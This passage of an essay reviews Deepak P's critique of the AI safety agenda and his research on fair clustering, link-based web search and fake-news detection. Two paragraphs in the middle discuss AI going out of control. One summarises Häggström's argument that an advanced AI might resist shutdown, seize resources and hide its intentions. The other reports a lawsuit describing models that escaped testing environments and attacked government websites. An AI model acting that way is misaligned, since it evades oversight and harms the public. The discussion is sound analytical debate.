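A safety agenda could also do harm by drawing attention away from other problems. Hoes and Gilardi tested one version of this idea in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments in 2024 with a total of 10,800 people, most of them American and 1,500 British. Some participants read five news items about AI as a threat to human existence. Others read about immediate harms such as bias, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read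 nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In later experiments, they also rated how likely the outcomes were and how much they would matter.

As one would expect, the existential stories raised participants' ratings of how capable AI was of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. They did not lower ratings of how capable AI was of causing immediate harm, which rose by 0.18 points in the first study.

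One result did hint that the existential stories distracted people from immediate harms. In the second study, people who had read them rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference fell just short of significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for multiple tests (adjusted p = 0.051). In the third and largest study, the ratings were 0.11 points higher, which was also not significant. Across the studies, participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

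The experiments are good evidence of how reading a few headlines affects public opinion within minutes, but Deepak P is worried about how governments and companies divide limited budgets and legislative time. A minister can care about bias as much as before and still fund a testing institute instead.

The mathematician Olle Häggström, who writes mostly from the safety side, reviews two earlier studies in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024). One found that attention and resources for AI ethics grew substantially in 2023, after the open letters about extinction, though other events that year could explain the growth. The other was an experiment in which people who had first read about safety concerns became more supportive of work on ethical problems. Häggström suggests this may be because attention to one danger increases the total attention people give to AI's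 effects. He does not consider the evidence conclusive.

Safety campaigners have their own reason to talk about present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that messages about extinction have not produced lasting public mobilisation. They tested messages on 1,063 people and found that people were more concerned about AI when the message was about jobs, relationships or mental health.

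Britain and the United States both dropped the word "safety" from the names of their AI institutes in 2025, and fairness did not gain from the change. This is some evidence that the word had not been crowding out fairness in government. When Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February, the government announced that the institute would not focus on bias. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June, with a mandate centred on national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Germany's newer institute also seems to be concerned mainly with cybersecurity, judging by how LawAI, a legal research institute, describes its founding decision.

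Deepak P was therefore right about where these institutions were heading. But critics could at least appeal to the old name, since the British institute once counted systemic discrimination as relevant to safety. Fairness also had opponents with no interest in safety, such as President Trump, who issued an order against "woke AI".

### The missing comparison

Near the end of the paper, Deepak P calls structural harm "the most potent negative consequence from AI" and warns that the safety debate may be "too risky for humanity" because it could normalize such harm. To support the first claim, he would need to compare structural harm with the worst consequence that safety researchers have in mind, which is that AI kills everyone, but he doesn't discuss catastrophic risk.

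Deepak P would need to answer the case in Häggström's essay. Häggström argues that it is possible to build machines far better than people at whatever it takes to gain control of the world, and that this may happen soon. Unless developers make sure such a machine shares human values, it may end up with other goals. Almost any goal would give it reasons to avoid being switched off, acquire resources, and hide its intentions until it was strong enough to win. Häggström admits that nobody has proved the claim about goals, but considers the arguments too strong to ignore. He complains that ethicists who dismiss the risk rarely explain where the reasoning fails.

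Deepak P could answer, without calling the risk imaginary, that structural harm is certain and already affects millions of people, while catastrophe is only possible. That is a serious argument, but it depends on how likely catastrophe is, and the events of 2026 have made a very low estimate harder to defend. The nonprofits' lawsuit describes models that escaped their testing environments and attacked government websites on their own. Those incidents were far from catastrophic, but they involved the kind of loss of control that Häggström fears.

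Much of the paper's argument does not depend on the ranking. A hiring system, for example, can discriminate unnoticed whether or not a future system might end civilisation. But the suggestion that attention to safety is itself a danger to humanity does depend on the ranking, because to judge it we would need to know how much danger that attention averts.

Häggström would rather have ethicists and safety researchers ally against people who want rapid AI development. He quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who argued in 2022 that both groups have the same problem, because the leading companies do not know how to control their AIs. The alliance is promising for the rejected applicant, since better control could help an employer remove a bias it never wanted. It may not help a gig platform's badly paid drivers, because the platform may already have full control of its algorithm.

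## Deepak P's research on fair clustering, web search and fake news

Before writing about AI safety, Deepak P worked on the rejected applicant's problem as an engineer. His papers on clustering support the second step of his safety argument, because they show how structural harm can arise when a system is working normally and why someone has to measure it deliberately. His later work on web search and fake news deals more with money and power. None of this research examines safety policy, so it can't settle whether a "safe AI" label protects harmful products or draws attention away from fairness.

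### One verdict for a whole cluster

In *Whither Fair Clustering?*, Deepak P (2020) describes how an employer with far too many applications could have a computer sort them into clusters of similar ones. Someone would read one application from each cluster and apply the same decision to the rest of that cluster. Deepak P has in mind government jobs in populous developing countries, where there might be hundreds of clusters.

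If a cluster consists mostly of women, rejecting everyone in it mostly affects women. Deleting the gender column does not prevent this. The standard method, K-Means, groups records around average points called centroids, so that each record is close to the centroid of its own cluster. It could still group applicants with long career gaps, most of whom may be women.

Abraham, Deepak P and Sundaram (2020), in *Fairness in Clustering with Multiple Sensitive Attributes*, ran K-Means on census records without showing it gender or four other sensitive attributes. In the most skewed of the five clusters, the share of women was typically more than 23 percentage points away from their share of the whole dataset. Their remedy, FairKM, adds a penalty to the quantity that K-Means tries to minimise:

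*total = K-Means loss + λ × fairness penalty*

The K-Means loss adds up the distances between records and their centroids, using only attributes relevant to the task. The number λ (lambda) sets how much fairness counts. For each sensitive attribute, a cluster contributes this much to the penalty:

*(cluster size ÷ dataset size)² × the average of (share in cluster − share in dataset)² over the attribute's values*

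For example, suppose a dataset has 100 applicants, half of them women, and a cluster of 20 includes 15 women. Women make up 0.75 of the cluster and 0.5 of the dataset, so the squared difference is 0.0625. Men are under-represented by the same amount, so the two squares add up to 0.125. The cluster's contribution is (0.2)² × 0.125/2 = 0.0025. This is small, but Abraham and colleagues recommend a large λ, roughly the square of the average cluster size. With five clusters, λ would be 400 and this cluster would add 1 to the total.

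FairKM goes through the records one at a time and moves each to whichever cluster gives the lowest total, for up to 30 rounds. Abraham and colleagues tested it on 15,682 records from the 1994 US census and on 161 physics problems about motion. They wanted each cluster of physics problems to have the same mix of five problem types, so that a teacher could turn the clusters into equally hard questionnaires. The table gives averages over 100 runs with five clusters. "Deviation" is the distance between a cluster's mix of groups and the dataset's, so lower is fairer.

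| Measure | Plain K-Means | FairKM |
|---|---|---|
| Census: deviation, average of five attributes | 0.0459 | 0.0278 |
| Census: deviation on gender | 0.0529 | 0.0183 |
| Census: deviation on native country | 0.0101 | 0.0113 |
| Census: separation of clusters (higher is better, maximum 1) | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| Physics: deviation, average of five problem types | 0.1704 | 0.0172 |
| Physics: separation of clusters | 0.039 | 0.015 |

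FairKM did slightly worse than K-Means on native country, which has 41 possible values, but better with 15 clusters. An earlier fair-clustering method did worse than K-Means on the census records, with an average deviation of 0.1201.

But the census clusters also became much less distinct, which matters when one application has to represent all the others. FairKM did not fully remove the skew either, and in the worst cluster the share of women was still about 10 percentage points off. The tests covered only the clusters, so they do not show what would happen to real applicants once an employer started making decisions.

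### People far from the centre

A cluster can have perfect proportions and still serve some of its members badly, because the application the employer reads as its representative may be very unlike theirs. In *Representativity Fairness in Clustering*, Deepak P and Abraham (2020) tried to make people's distances from their cluster's representative more equal.

Deepak P and Abraham illustrate the idea with four points: (2,1), (1,2), (2,3) and (5,2). K-Means would put the representative at the average, (2.5,2), which is 2.50 from the last point but no more than 1.50 from any of the others. Moving it to (3,2) brings it closer to the outlier and cuts the largest distance to 2.00, but takes it farther from the other three points and raises the average distance from 1.56 to 1.71. The variance, a measure of how unequal the distances are, falls from 0.32 to 0.09 by the paper's formula. (The paper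 prints 0.43 and 0.11, which come from dividing by three instead of four.) They cite John Rawls's principle that any inequalities should work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged.

Deepak P and Abraham's method adds two terms to the K-Means loss, one that puts extra weight on large distances and one for the largest distance. They tested it on five public datasets of 150 to 20,867 records, none of them about people. The largest distance was lower than with K-Means on all five. On Avila it fell from 43.00 to 14.28, but on Iris, a small set of flower measurements, it fell only from 1.66 to 1.63. They report an average improvement of 46.81%, but they divide each gain by the new, smaller distance, and most of the figure comes from Avila. Dividing by the K-Means distance instead gives an average reduction of about 19%. The method also made the average distance about 5% worse.

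Treating individuals equally is not the same as treating groups equally. Simoes, Deepak P and MacCarthaigh (2022), in *Cluster-level Group Representativity Fairness in k-means Clustering*, point out that a group may be far from the representative in one cluster and close to it in another. For example, women's average squared distance could be 4 and men's 2 in one cluster, with the figures reversed in a second cluster of the same size and make-up. The overall averages would be equal, but in each cluster one group's average would be twice the other's. Simoes and colleagues write that averaging across clusters acts as "a veneer to conceal" such unfairness, and Deepak P later used the same image for the safety label. Their method improves the position of the worst-off group in each cluster.

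### Doubts about fair clustering

In *Whither Fair Clustering?*, Deepak P called the field "quite parochial in outlook", and his criticisms apply to much of his own work. Most methods treat each attribute as either sensitive or relevant to the task, then aim for equal proportions on the sensitive ones. He gives the example of a career break after a failed start-up, which isn't a sensitive attribute like gender but which he thinks should not count heavily against a candidate. A public employer might also want to give credit to someone from a deprived region who showed exceptional interest in a trade despite having few facilities, which equal proportions would not achieve.

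He also complained that researchers measured how far their methods fell short of perfect balance, but not whom they disadvantaged. Methods based on K-Means probably make most of their adjustments at the edges of clusters. Someone with a medium-length career break might be grouped with people who had none or with people who had long ones, and win or lose a job as a result. Deepak P thought this pattern was likely but did not test for it. It is still a serious worry for a method like FairKM, whose tests measured only the clusters' proportions and coherence.

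The third and most practical criticism is that FairKM tries to balance every cluster, while applicants care about the final shortlist. If an employer shortlists a cluster of 15 women and 5 men and another of 5 women and 15 men, the shortlist has 20 of each. FairKM would have penalised both clusters, and perhaps made them less coherent, without making the shortlist any fairer. Deepak P suggests running the clustering again after each decision, with a fairness target adjusted for the earlier choices. Alternatively, the program could identify pairs of clusters that should get the same decision.

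Certifying a hiring tool on its own is harder because the same clusters can lead to a balanced shortlist or a very unequal one, depending on the employer's decisions. An auditor would therefore have to count the people on the final list.

### Web search and the trade in links

Deepak P has also written about technologies whose problems a better formula might not solve. In *ChatGPT is not OK!*, a short piece in *AI & Society*, he objects to more than the chatbot's false statements. In the 2023 survey of AI in elections, he and two colleagues considered the risks of using AI for tasks such as maintaining voter lists and checking voters' identities. His fullest political analysis is of search engines.

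In *On the Political Economy of Link-based Web Search*, Deepak P, Steinhoff and Simoes (2024) complain that researchers working on fair search often add constraints to make results more diverse but show little interest in how the unfairness came about. A similar complaint applies to FairKM's penalty, which corrects skewed clusters without addressing why women have longer career gaps. The 2024 paper traces the unfairness in search to the way search engines use links.

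Early search engines such as AltaVista mostly matched words in a query with words on a page. Website owners soon learned to stuff their pages with popular keywords. In the late 1990s Google introduced PageRank, which scores a page by how many other pages link to it and how important those pages are. The score doesn't depend on the query. Google combines it with how well the page's content matches the query, so a page with a high score can outrank a more relevant one.

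According to Deepak P and colleagues, this turned links into a commodity. Website owners can add keywords to their own pages, but they need other people to provide links, and may have to advertise or pay to get them. A lender that buys links to its mortgage page can recover the money from new customers. An academic who writes a better guide to mortgages and gives it away has no such income. The lender therefore has a lasting advantage, which Deepak P and colleagues call commercial bias.

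The advantage also grows, because people find visible pages more easily and link to them more often, which makes them still more visible. A popular food delivery platform can attract restaurants because its links help them more than a smaller rival's would, and the extra restaurants make the platform more popular. Deepak P and colleagues call this a Matthew effect, in which those who already have most receive most. They argue that over time it has helped turn the web from an information system into a marketplace.

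Deepak P and colleagues also make an argument about labour, drawing on Marx. Everyone who adds a link to a website makes a small recommendation, which the search company uses without paying, although it pays the programmers who write its matching software. By relying more on links, search engines moved from mainly paid work towards unpaid work, which suits a business that wants to raise its profits. But the people who create links may not see it as work, and many of them benefit from a search engine that finds what they want. The researchers do not try to work out what the labour is worth or who gains overall.

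In this account, a search engine could rank every page as its designers intended and still favour businesses with money to spend on links. In that respect, it resembles the imaginary ride-hailing app Suber. Deepak P and colleagues say they intend to study the gig economy next.

The paper is limited as evidence of structural harm, though, because its argument is theoretical and it offers no new measurements. It cites a 2004 study that noted a bias towards commercial sites but could not explain it. Deepak P and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how the trade in links has affected the structure of the web. Businesses could already pay for keyword-stuffed pages before PageRank existed, so links may not be the main cause of the bias. A researcher could test this by ranking the same pages with and without link scores and comparing how many commercial sites reach the top.

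Deepak P and colleagues briefly describe an alternative in which a search engine would give pages visibility in proportion to their usefulness. If one page were slightly more useful than another, it would appear first slightly more often, instead of every time. Some systems that recommend accommodation or job candidates already do something like this, because hosts and candidates may leave if they never get attention. Website owners have less bargaining power because search companies assume the owners will stay.

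### Detecting fake news in India

Deepak P's work on fake news combines technical and political concerns. Deepak P (2021) devotes a chapter of *Data Science for Fake News*, a book written with colleagues, to the ethics of automatic detection. Most detectors learn from past articles that people have labelled real or fake. The chapter discusses the problems of relying on past data and the tension between accuracy and fairness. For example, a detector that correctly labelled all 950 articles in a majority language and mislabelled all 50 in a minority language would be 95% accurate, but useless to readers of the minority language.

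Mandava, Deepak P and Bhadra (2025), in *News about Global North considered Truthful!*, investigated a similar problem between regions. They suggest that in news outlets from the Global South, meaning poorer regions such as South Asia and Africa, stories about richer countries are less likely to be fake than stories about home. Their explanation is that any story can earn money by attracting attention, but people also pay for fake news to change opinions. Few would pay Chinese media to spread lies about an American presidential candidate, because the readers can't vote in the election.

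To test this, they compared real and fake articles from a widely used dataset of mostly American news with real and fake articles from India. "United States" appeared in 5.08% of the real Indian articles and 1.23% of the fake ones, "Britain" in 1.34% and 0.27%, and "Trump" in 4.55% and 2.44%. In a sample with equal numbers of real and fake Indian articles, about four in five of those mentioning the United States would therefore be real.

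The pattern in these data is clear, but its cause is uncertain because the real and fake Indian articles came from different collections, and whoever compiled the fake ones may have focused on Indian controversies. India also can't represent the whole Global South, and Mandava and colleagues acknowledge that their generalisation may fail for some pairs of regions.

They then trained a detector on each region's news and tested it on the other's:

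| Training data | Test data | Fake articles missed | Real articles wrongly called fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global North | India | 482 of 937 (51%) | 285 of 890 (32%) |
| India | Global North | 847 of 937 (90%) | 6 of 890 (1%) |

The first detector labelled 58% of all the articles correctly, and the second 53%. Calling every article fake would have scored 51%. The first row supports the warning that a company should not assume a detector trained on American news will work in India. It is weaker evidence of the cause, since almost any detector might struggle with unfamiliar names and topics.

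The second row fits the explanation better. If a detector has learned from Indian news that foreign names are a sign of truth, it should label nearly all American news as real, and this one did. But it also missed far more fake news than the detector trained on news from the Global North, so the problem affects richer countries too. Mandava and colleagues say the second case is less likely in practice, because richer countries dominate computing and AI. They do not report how well either detector did on news from its own region, so it is unclear how much of the error came from the change of region.

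Cues other than names may also work differently from one region to another. In an earlier study from 2024, Deepak P and other colleagues examined geopolitical bias in how detectors use emotion. Mandava and colleagues expect to find further differences within the Global South, where many marginalised communities are less visible in digital media than in traditional media. Digital news used to train a detector may include few examples from those communities, and a single accuracy figure for the whole country would not show how the detector performs for them.
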